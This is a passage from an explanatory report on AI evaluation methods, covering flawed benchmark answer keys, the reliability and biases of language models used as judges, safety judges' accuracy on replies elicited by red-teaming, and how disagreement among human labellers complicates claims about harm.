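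Some corrections depend on how one reads the question. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller draft model propose words, which the main model accepts or rejects. One question is how often the main model accepts a proposal when the same model is used for both roles. The original answer was "less than always", because rounding may differ between the two roles on real hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to "always", which follows from the formula. Their answer is better if the question is about the algorithm, but the original describes what can happen on an actual machine.

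FutureHouse's rate is also open to dispute. The benchmark's makers later reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two figures need not match, because FutureHouse counted answers contradicted by published literature, while the later review counted answers that experts disagreed with.

Auditors also find high rates of faulty questions when they do not start from the ones a model got wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that physicists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials, and found faults in 30. They also reviewed 56 of the 70 research-level problems in CritPt and found faults in 21. They lacked experts for the other 14.

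CMT-Benchmark also gives better evidence than the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam of how much faulty questions lower scores. The physicists repaired 29 of CMT-Benchmark's questions and dropped only one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the physicists removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. Removing those questions would raise its score even if their answer keys had been right.

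### Correct keys and faulty comparisons

A program can reject a correct answer even when the key is right, because it may not recognise that two expressions are equivalent. PHYBench, another physics benchmark, includes a problem about the tension in a rope tied round three balls with a fourth on top. The reference answer is (√6/18)P, where P is the weight of a ball. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity. PHYBench's program measures how many changes would turn one expression into the other, and it gave the answer no credit. Truong and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which a grader rejects "4.00" because the key gives "4".

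These mistakes can account for most of a model's apparent failures. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56 of 100 questions on every attempt. The physicists attributed 40 of these failures to the grading program, 13 to the question or its reference answer, and only three to the model. On a sample of 100 questions from PRISM-Physics, which also compares answers by fixed rules, they attributed 48 of 74 failures to the program and none to the model. On UGPhysics, which adds a judge model to its fixed rules, they attributed only three of 22 failures to the grader.

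The physicists found that 95% of the rejections in four benchmarks were undeserved. As in most of the audits above, nobody reviewed the answers that these graders had accepted, so the 95% is their error rate on rejected answers only.

### Audits by interested parties

OpenAI audited tests used to score its own models. It has a much stronger interest in finding over-strict tests, which make its models look worse than they are, than in finding lax ones. It also started from o3's failures, which made over-strict tests the most likely finding. However, OpenAI reported evidence in its February audit that its own model had seen the answers. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, it reported lax tests that inflate scores, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of that benchmark.

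Other auditors may have interests too. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, which compete on the same benchmarks. FutureHouse used its own agent for its audit. Yue and Vance are at a university, as are most of the physicists, whose work received funding from Yale and a trading firm, Jump Trading. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems, and its model scored 88.4% on the corrected version, close to the 87.5% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the physicists' version. This only partly confirms the physicists' results, because the two versions differ and Anthropic has the same interest as OpenAI in finding faults that lower scores.

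An auditor's interests matter less if the audit's design leaves little room for choice. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes such a design for a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Experts examined all 73 reference queries that the researchers suspected of being wrong. They also examined random samples of 40 from the 130 where the test had rejected a model's answer without giving grounds to blame the reference, and 40 from the 305 where it had never rejected an answer. The researchers shuffled the queries, hid the groups and the models' answers from the experts, and fixed the rule for interpreting the results before any expert gave a label. The sample from the 305 can reveal wrong references that an audit of failures would miss.

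## How reliable are language models as judges?

There is no answer key for whether an essay is persuasive or a chatbot's reply is harmful. An evaluator can pay people to grade the outputs, which is slow and expensive, or use a language model as a judge.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran what they describe as the largest systematic test of judge models to date. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on three public test sets and collected about 541,000 judgements. In MT-Bench, experts compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items, in areas such as mathematics and coding, labelled by objective correctness. Each RewardBench item pairs a good answer with a worse one.

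On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa.

### What 90% agreement can hide

Imagine two judges that each grade 100 answers. Most of the answers that judge A sees are good, while judge B sees as many bad answers as good ones. Both agree with the reference labels on 90 answers:

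| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 89 of 92 | 45 of 50 |
| Bad answers failed | 1 of 8 | 45 of 50 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Judge A caught one of the eight bad answers. If the evaluator had passed every answer without a judge, she would have agreed with the labels on 92 answers, two more than judge A did. Judge B's verdicts separate good answers from bad ones fairly well.

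On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report 85% raw agreement between the judges and experts, but a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. If the three possible verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw agreement leaves out pairs that experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all the comparisons. So when the experts pick a winner, the judges usually pick the same one, but they often disagree with the experts about whether there is a winner.

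The best judges did much better on the other two sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with JudgeBench's labels on about 96% of items, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.88, and both reached about 0.9 on RewardBench. Newer judges tended to be better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, although all three scored about 0.45 on MT-Bench. These results may understate what current judges can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off the written reasoning that some of the models normally produce before answering.

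A judge's good result on one test set is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. This is partly because the MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences move a judge several places. The sets also measure different things, since an expert may prefer an answer for reasons other than its correctness. An evaluator who used the MT-Bench ranking to choose a judge for checking mathematics would have chosen badly.

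### Consistent but biased verdicts

A judge that compares two answers may favour the first or the last one it sees, which is called position bias. To measure this, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62%.

Both were also among the most consistent judges. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, the two scored 0.992 and 0.988 on a reliability scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would contain no information about the answers.

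Of the 16 judges that took both tests, only these two combined high reliability with strong position bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, chose each position almost exactly half the time. Even judges with little overall bias can change their verdict on a pair when the order changes. The median judge did so on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

Norman and colleagues use their findings to propose a minimum protocol for using a language model as a judge. Evaluators should report kappa alongside raw agreement and show the judge every pair in both orders. They should run the judge at least three times, with the provider generating a new reply each time, and use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness. If the repeated verdicts have a reliability above 0.95, evaluators should confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before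 calling the judge reliable.

The protocol requires few resources and would have exposed both of the biased judges. It does not cover self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists among the known biases. It also doesn't require evaluators to report sensitivity and specificity separately, or to test the judge on the kind of output they want to grade.

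### Judges that pass nearly everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Consensus* why the two rates need to be reported separately. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, which made it possible to check the judges.

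Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but failed less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this weakness hardly affected overall accuracy. For example, a judge that passes 96% of valid feedback and fails 25% of invalid feedback would, out of 1,000 pieces, pass 888 of the 925 valid ones and 56 of the 75 invalid ones, so it would be right 91% of the time.

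But a pass from this judge is only weak evidence that feedback is valid. Of the 944 pieces it passes, 94% are valid, compared with 92.5% of all the feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a plain-language summary of the study, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". The judge's fails are more useful, because about a third of the pieces it fails are invalid. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 121%, so each verdict still meets the weak condition that Sober's argument gives for counting as evidence, though a pass only just does.

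Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A judge with those rates would be right about 82% of the time on the same 1,000 pieces. An evaluator who chose by raw agreement would therefore prefer a judge that catches half as many mistakes.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because most of them missed the same mistakes. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a rule that rejected feedback if at least four judges objected to it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. But they needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold, so an evaluator without labels could not have known to use it.

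The study covers a single task, and its judges date from mid-2025 or earlier. A newer experiment found the same tendency in a much milder form. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained. In the 180 cases where its output was usable, it was wrong on 4.7% of the items. It accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones.

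The judge's specificity was about 90%, compared with less than 25% for most judges in the Singapore study. Much of the difference is probably due to the task, since checking whether a short answer contains a stated claim is easier than working out whether advice about a faulty program is right. When Zhu set the pass mark between four and seven claims out of ten, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision 90% to 96% of the time. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so rewriting a few lines might remove many of the errors.

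Zhu's results also show that KR-20, a statistic some evaluators use to estimate a judge's reliability, mostly reflects the test instead. KR-20 measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, and it requires no reference labels. Although the judge made errors, KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts on the same answers. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed from one another, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

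### Judge models compared with human graders

An imperfect judge may still be better than the people who would otherwise do the grading. At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five models on four sets of material that experts had already marked. They measured the average distance between the model's mark and the experts' mark, as a percentage of the marking scale. On two of the sets they also asked three non-experts to mark the same kind of material. These are the errors for GPT-4.1, which worked from a single rubric:

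| Material | GPT-4.1 | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Written answers about laboratory biology | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Models' replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | not tested |
| AI agents' work on a biology task | 3.8% | not tested |

On the essays, which are scored from 1 to 6, the error was less than one mark, and the advantage over the non-experts was statistically significant. For biology, the advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. Dev and colleagues call the comparison a small pilot, but they estimate that the model needs less than a thousandth as much time and money.

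The figure of 9 to 25 percentage points in RAND's summary is how much the single rubric reduced error compared with weaker baseline graders. The remaining error ranged from about 4% to 26% of the scale, depending on the model and the material.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. When Dev and colleagues had a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error on the replies to harmful requests rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. The good results therefore apply to a particular model using a particular rubric, and an evaluator who rewords the rubric, even to improve it, needs to check the judge again.

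Other research supports using language models to judge matters of opinion. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. In a 2023 study it cites, GPT-4 matched the consensus of human raters more often than individual raters did. An evaluator who would accept a single human rater has little reason to reject such a judge, though matching the level of agreement between people is a low standard on questions that divide them sharply.

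For clear cases, the choice among strong judge models may not matter much. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared four judge models' decisions about what position an assistant had taken in each of 300 conversations. Any two judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly where the assistant's reply fell between neutrality and taking a side. The paper found no sign that any one judge was systematically biased, though all four could share a mistake.

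### Noticing the changes that matter

Most bias tests change something that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gave every output the same verdict would pass all these tests. A fuller test would also change something relevant and check that the verdict changes.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues had language models decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, removing "over 60" from "The drug may reduce pain in adults over 60" makes the claim cover more people, and removing "may" makes it more certain. Either edit could turn an acceptable claim into an exaggeration, but rearranging the sentence should not change the judge's decision.

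Chen and colleagues had three annotators, rather than a model, decide which edits mattered. The annotators compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect. They also dropped two kinds of supposedly harmless edit that lengthened the sentence, because the annotators could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

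On average, the seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They changed their verdict more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (38.3%) than when it made the claim more certain (26.2%). When an edit removed a cautious word such as "may", they changed their verdict only 21% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the meaningful edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%.

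The gap between 94.5% and 31.9% is partly a result of the method. Each judge gave a numerical score, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-offs so that every judge ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits. More sensitive cut-offs would have caught more of the meaningful edits but also more of the harmless ones. Even at these cut-offs, the judges were nearly six times as likely to react to a meaningful edit as to a harmless one, so their verdicts were informative. The experiment shows that a judge can consistently ignore harmless edits and still miss many meaningful ones. However, the 31.9% rate may not apply to stronger models or other criteria, because most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models and the experiment tested only one kind of judgement.

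Chen and colleagues also suggest why ordinary checks miss this weakness. They trained a simple program to predict the preferred answer from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It matched 67.4% of the human choices on MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels on RewardBench, compared with 50% for guessing on either. A judge could therefore agree with people partly by relying on features that have nothing to do with quality. Length is probably not the main such feature for current judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), though they tested only one set of instructions.

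### Why a checked judge can fail on new material

Checking a judge on a set of outputs is evidence of how reliable it is on similar outputs, but the outputs that matter most in safety testing may be quite different. For example, a developer might check a judge on ordinary refusals and plainly harmful replies, and an evaluator might then use it on replies from models that testers have deliberately pushed into breaking their rules.

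*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges with human labels on replies from four open-weight models. The models replied to 100 harmful requests under five testing methods. The requests came from HarmBench, the collection from which RAND also drew its replies to harmful requests.

The paper identifies three ways the material can shift. The testing method can change the text, because some methods produce distorted replies unlike anything in the original check. The model being tested can change, and a judge that has learned to recognise one model's way of refusing may misread another's. The subject can also change, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. The combined effect of these changes can be hard to predict. When testers made the harmful requests directly, HarmBench's own judge correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B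 and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

People labelled the replies on a scale from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it scored 3 (partial help with substantial caveats) or higher. The labels measure the model's willingness to comply, so a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. Some disagreements may come from judges that looked for usable instructions instead. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz, for another 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' labels, they agreed with 95% of the judgements about whether a reply was harmful.

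The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to one passage of the paper and 53% according to another, little better than the 50% expected from guessing on this sample. For one judge, the researchers tried every possible cut-off on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, and none separated harmful from harmless replies well.

However, the way the researchers chose the sample made it much harder to judge than everyday material. They had people label only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful, because most replies were refusals or irrelevant text and labelling thousands of these would have used up the budget. For the main accuracy figures, they also balanced the sample so that half of the replies for each combination of model and method were harmful according to the human labels, which left 2,746 replies.

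The sample contains only replies that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful, so its harmless replies are unusually easy to misjudge. The judges' near-chance accuracy on this sample therefore doesn't apply to all outputs. If 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals that a judge marks correctly, and it marks 55 of the remaining 100 correctly, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The sample also can't be used to measure how often the other judges would catch harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, because it contains none.

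The results do apply when an evaluator uses a second judge to check what the first has flagged. On a balanced sample, 57% accuracy means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 114%, compared with 100% for random guessing, so a second judge this accurate would add very little evidence. A panel might not help much either, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. All four were specialised safety judges from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how well the best current general-purpose models would judge the same replies.

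The figures in the March 2026 text are also inconsistent. The text gives the number of labelled replies as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. It reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is only 22% of 6,642. The counts are more likely to be right than the percentages, because the text also reports that each level of the harm scale has fewer replies than the level below it. If so, the top three levels can't contain more than 60% of the replies, which rules out 78%. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the labelled replies that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful were harmless.

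### Picking the best of many outputs

Some procedures generate many outputs for each task and keep one that the judge passes, so even a small error rate can make a false pass likely. Suppose a model cannot do a task, and the judge wrongly passes 1% of its attempts. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge correctly fails all 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one false pass is about 63%. That chance is about 10% with 10 attempts, and a false pass is almost certain with 1,000.

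Even when a model can sometimes do a task, most of the attempts that an accurate judge passes can be wrong. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the judge passes every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones, it will pass about ten wrong attempts for every correct one. About 91% of the attempts it passes will then be wrong, even though it judges about 99% of all attempts correctly.

In safety testing, evaluators often count a request as a success for the tester if the judge marks any of the replies as harmful, so collecting more replies creates more chances for a false alarm. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* collects up to 10,000 replies to a single request. Even if all 10,000 were harmless, a judge that wrongly marked one harmless reply in 1,000 would mark about ten of them as harmful. In one of the paper's comparisons, this method had the highest reported success rate, but the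 lowest after the researchers adjusted for the judge's false alarms.

A judge's errors are rarely independent in practice, which can make a false pass less likely over repeated attempts. Suppose the judge never errs on half of the tasks and wrongly passes 2% of attempts on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one false pass in 100 attempts is 43%, compared with 63% if errors were independent and equally likely on every task. But if a search uses the judge's scores to decide what to try next, it may find outputs that the judge overrates instead of better ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of the replies' harmfulness did not consistently rise as such searches went on.

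The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. This works well against occasional random errors, but not against a consistent flaw in the judge. Selection still reduces the work of human checking, because it leaves few replies to read. For 100 requests with 10,000 replies each, the judge grades a million replies, but a person who reads one flagged reply per request reads at most 100.

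## What is the right verdict when competent people disagree?

Researchers usually check judge models against human labels. But competent people often disagree on questions such as whether a reply is harmful, and an evaluator has to work out why before treating their labels as a standard.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly. The chatbot describes a five-day water fast and adds that people with medical conditions should see a doctor first. Three of five labellers mark the reply "harmless" and two mark it "harmful", so the dataset records "harmless".

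### Three explanations for one split

The two labellers who chose "harmful" may have been careless. If they skimmed the reply and missed the advice about seeing a doctor, they would probably change their labels on a second reading.

The labellers may have disagreed because the instruction was ambiguous. "Harmful" could mean dangerous to a healthy adult who follows the advice exactly, or dangerous to anyone likely to ask the question. If three labellers read it the first way and two the second, all five might have agreed once the evaluator told them which she meant.

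Or the question may have more than one defensible answer. All five may have read the reply carefully and understood the instruction the same way, but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Two think a reply that could badly hurt someone with an eating disorder is harmful even if most readers would be fine. The other three think the warning is enough, and neither group can point to a mistake by the other.

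All three explanations occur in practice. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and stopped treating different but equally correct answers as disagreements, they agreed on at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. The annotators had usually interpreted the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

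### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Majority vote works well for correcting careless errors. If each item has one right answer, and each of five labellers finds it 90% of the time independently of the others, the majority will be right on 99% of items. Only about 8% of items will split three to two, and the majority will be right on 90% of those.

If the instruction is ambiguous, the majority label reflects whichever reading more labellers happened to adopt, and the evaluator does not learn which.

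When several answers are defensible, the vote discards the information she needs. Suppose 40% of competent labellers would call the fasting reply harmful after careful thought. A random panel of five then has a 32% chance of producing a majority for "harmful", so the recorded label depends partly on who was on the panel. A larger panel would make "harmless" a more predictable result, but the 40% would still disagree with it. If the recorded label is "harmless", a classifier loses as much credit for marking the fasting reply as harmful as it would for marking a birthday greeting as harmful. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) uses a similar three-to-two split over hate speech to argue that majority labels fail to capture how differently people understand toxicity.

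Asking people the same question twice is one way to distinguish carelessness from settled opinion. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to data from Google's Jigsaw unit, in which four to ten people rated each of 1.8 million online comments as toxic or not. The data included about 100,000 repeat ratings, where someone rated the same comment more than once.

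If a labeller departs from her usual answer with probability p, two of her answers will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). For comments that about 60% of labellers had called toxic, r was 29.1%, which makes p about 17.6%. With two possible labels, the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic" is then:

usual share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

If the fasting reply resembles these comments, correcting for labellers' inconsistency would change the split only from 60–40 to about 65–35, though five labels are too few for a precise estimate. Most of the disagreement would remain even if every labeller always gave her usual answer.

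Gordon and colleagues are best known for reporting that measured performance at detecting toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once they took disagreement into account, but the two figures describe different classifiers. Both are ROC AUC scores, which give the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best published classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels. The 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical classifier that always returns the majority label, and so would score a perfect 1 against those labels. Gordon and colleagues also trained a real classifier, whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.726 when they accounted for disagreement.

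The imaginary classifier lost so much because people who find a comment toxic are often outnumbered. It matched only 49% of the individual judgements that a comment was toxic. On tasks with less disagreement, majority labels matched 99.7% of individual judgements about which meaning of a word a sentence used, and 91.1% of those about what a small photograph showed.

The 0.73 limit is approximate. Gordon and colleagues got 0.81 when they estimated the labellers' inconsistency by another method. The limit also applies only to classifiers that answer yes or no, and one that ranked comments by how many people would object could score higher. But a more capable yes-or-no classifier than those of 2021 would have the same problem, because a single decision cannot satisfy people who want opposite decisions.

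### Pictures with several correct labels

Sometimes different labels do not conflict, because one photograph can have several plausible labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that this is true of roughly 20% of ImageNet photographs. Other estimates range from 11.0% to 33.3%. The highest comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which aimed to label the photographs exhaustively.

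*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the extreme example of a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard and an iPod. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators picked the main object in 2,156 photographs that contained several objects, and for 650 of them most annotators chose something other than the official label. This often happened when the official label named something distinctive, such as a pickelhaube (a spiked helmet), but another object, such as a military uniform, was more prominent.

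An evaluator can solve most of this problem by accepting any label that is true of the photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that doing so leaves the ranking of models largely unchanged but shrinks the differences between them. The evaluator cannot do the same with the fasting reply, because it cannot be both harmful and harmless, but she can ask each labeller whether both verdicts would be reasonable.

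### When one labeller would accept either verdict

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking for labels. Under forced choice, the usual method, a labeller must pick one option. Under the alternative, she marks every option that could reasonably apply, and the paper calls her answer a response set.

Two panels can give the same forced choices for very different reasons:

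| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who think only "harmless" is reasonable | 3 | 1 |
| Labellers who think only "harmful" is reasonable | 2 | 0 |
| Labellers who think both are reasonable | 0 | 4 |
| Forced choice: harmless to harmful | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| Labellers who would accept "harmful" | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Panel A is divided, while panel B mostly agrees that the case is borderline, and its four undecided labellers happened to split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people answer, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions cover borderline cases, for instance by offering a "maybe" option.

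Borderline replies can mislead an evaluator who is choosing a judge model. Suppose people rate both "harmless" and "harmful" as reasonable verdicts on a reply, but usually pick "harmless" when they have to choose. Suppose a judge model also rates both as reasonable, but picks "harmful". The evaluator will record a disagreement, even though the people and the model agree on which verdicts are reasonable. She may then prefer a model that assesses borderline replies less accurately but happens to pick the same verdicts as people.

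Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the study, which had eight judges, forced choice ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh on toxicity. Response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

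The reversal depends on an assumption. In another analysis of toxicity data, Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices, so they had to assume how often people who had not called a comment toxic would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. If the share was 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched people's decisions better. At 30% or more, Mistral Small did. An evaluator who has only forced choices therefore needs to collect response sets from people to find out which judge is better.

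Response sets also leave the final decision to whoever uses the judge. The moderator of a children's forum might remove every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while the moderator of a political forum might remove only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading.

### One label, a distribution or a chosen panel

Some people hold that each item has one correct label, which labellers would find with better guidelines. This is plausible for the fasting reply if the instruction was ambiguous. If the evaluator defined "harmful" as likely to injure a healthy adult who follows the reply exactly, the labellers might agree.

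But definitions often achieve less than this. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a case in which researchers who knew the definition of hate speech had a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, of only 0.38. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which giving labellers a definition did little to improve their agreement. An evaluator can always force agreement with a stricter rule, such as "mark every reply that describes a fast as harmful". The labels will then reliably show which replies describe a fast, but the people who thought this reply was harmless will still think so.

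Others treat the disagreement as information worth keeping. Guerdan and colleagues include Barbara Plank, who studies language technology, in this group, and Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty have made a similar argument about crowdsourced labels. On this view, the reference for the fasting reply is the whole distribution, 40% "harmful" and 60% "harmless", and a good judge model predicts something close to it. The distribution describes the reply better than "harmless" does, and it distinguishes contested replies from clear ones. But the developer must still decide whether to let the chatbot give such replies, and Gordon and colleagues point out that even a perfect prediction of the split can lead to decisions that many people reject.

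A distribution also depends on who the labellers are. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in *When the Majority is Wrong*, note that the group a hateful statement targets may be a small fraction of those who label it. Similarly, suppose 5% of the labellers have had an eating disorder, and 90% of them call the fasting reply harmful, compared with 20% of the others. The overall figure is then 23.5%, which barely reflects the views of the people most at risk.

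The evaluator can instead state whose judgement counts. *Jury Learning* proposes a classifier whose user specifies which people or groups decide, and in what proportion. For online abuse, an evaluator might give women and Black people a central place on the jury because they are common targets of harassment. For the fasting reply, the evaluator might choose dietitians and people who have recovered from eating disorders. Readers can then dispute that choice, which is hard to do when a dataset's labels come from whoever accepted the work.

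A company that chooses its own panel could pick a lenient one. Members of a demographic group also disagree with each other more than choosing panelists by group may suggest. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that adjusting a toxicity classifier's threshold for each individual improved accuracy by 86%, while adjusting it for each demographic group improved accuracy by only 22%. Even a carefully chosen panel can therefore split three to two, and the evaluator will need a rule for that case.

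For a label such as "harmful", these approaches work best together. A better guideline removes disagreements caused by ambiguity, and the distribution records those that remain. But somebody still has to choose the panel and decide how many objections are enough.

### What a claim about harm has to state

Suppose the evaluator collects 100 replies and has five dietitians label each one. No dietitian marks 70 of the replies as harmful. One dietitian objects to 8 of the others, two object to 10, three to 5, four to 3, and all five to 4. The harmful rate depends on how many objections she requires:

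| A reply counts as harmful if | Harmful rate |
|---|---|
| at least one dietitian objects | 30% |
| at least two object | 22% |
| at least three object | 12% |
| all five object | 4% |

The claim "The chatbot gives harmful replies 12% of the time" is therefore incomplete. The evaluator could say that 12% of the replies were marked harmful by at least three of five dietitians applying a published guideline. She should also say how she recruited the dietitians. Similarly, an evaluator who reports a faithfulness rate has to state which of Young's two standards she used, mention or dependence.

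Sometimes the choice of rule does not affect the conclusion. If the company claims a harmful rate of at most 2%, the labels contradict it under all four rules. A claim of at most 15% is consistent with the labels if a reply needs three objections to count as harmful, but not if two are enough, so the company and its critics have to discuss which rule suits the purpose. Requiring all five dietitians to object would be a strange choice for a chatbot that advises teenagers, because one lenient dietitian could then clear any reply.

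An evaluator who states the panel and the guideline makes the claim relative to them, but the claim can still be false. If another evaluator recruits dietitians in the same way, gives them the same guideline and finds a rate of 30% under the same rule, the 12% is in doubt. Individual labels can be wrong too. A labeller may misread the reply, ignore the guideline, contradict his own earlier answer or rely on a false belief. If he marks the fasting reply as harmless because he thinks people with diabetes can stop eating for five days without adjusting their insulin, he is mistaken about medicine, and being on the panel does not make his label defensible. Disagreement about the fast also does not extend to every other reply. If someone labels instructions for poisoning a relative as harmless, the evaluator can reject that label without first deciding how much risk is acceptable in diet advice.

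## How can a grader be checked without an endless chain of graders?

Suppose an evaluator checks a judge model against the five dietitians' majority labels. The judge agrees with them on 90 of 100 replies, but this is evidence of the judge's accuracy only if the dietitians are usually right. She could ask a more senior panel to check their labels, but then she would need a reason to trust that panel. If every grader has to be checked against another grader that has already been checked, the checking never ends.

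The missing check can make a large difference. If the dietitians are right on 85 of the 100 replies and the judge agrees with them on 90, the judge may be right on as many as 95 or as few as 75. It is right on 95 if all ten disagreements are the dietitians' mistakes. It is right on 75 if all ten are its own mistakes, because it then also repeats the dietitians' 15 mistakes.

### Agreement with unexamined labels

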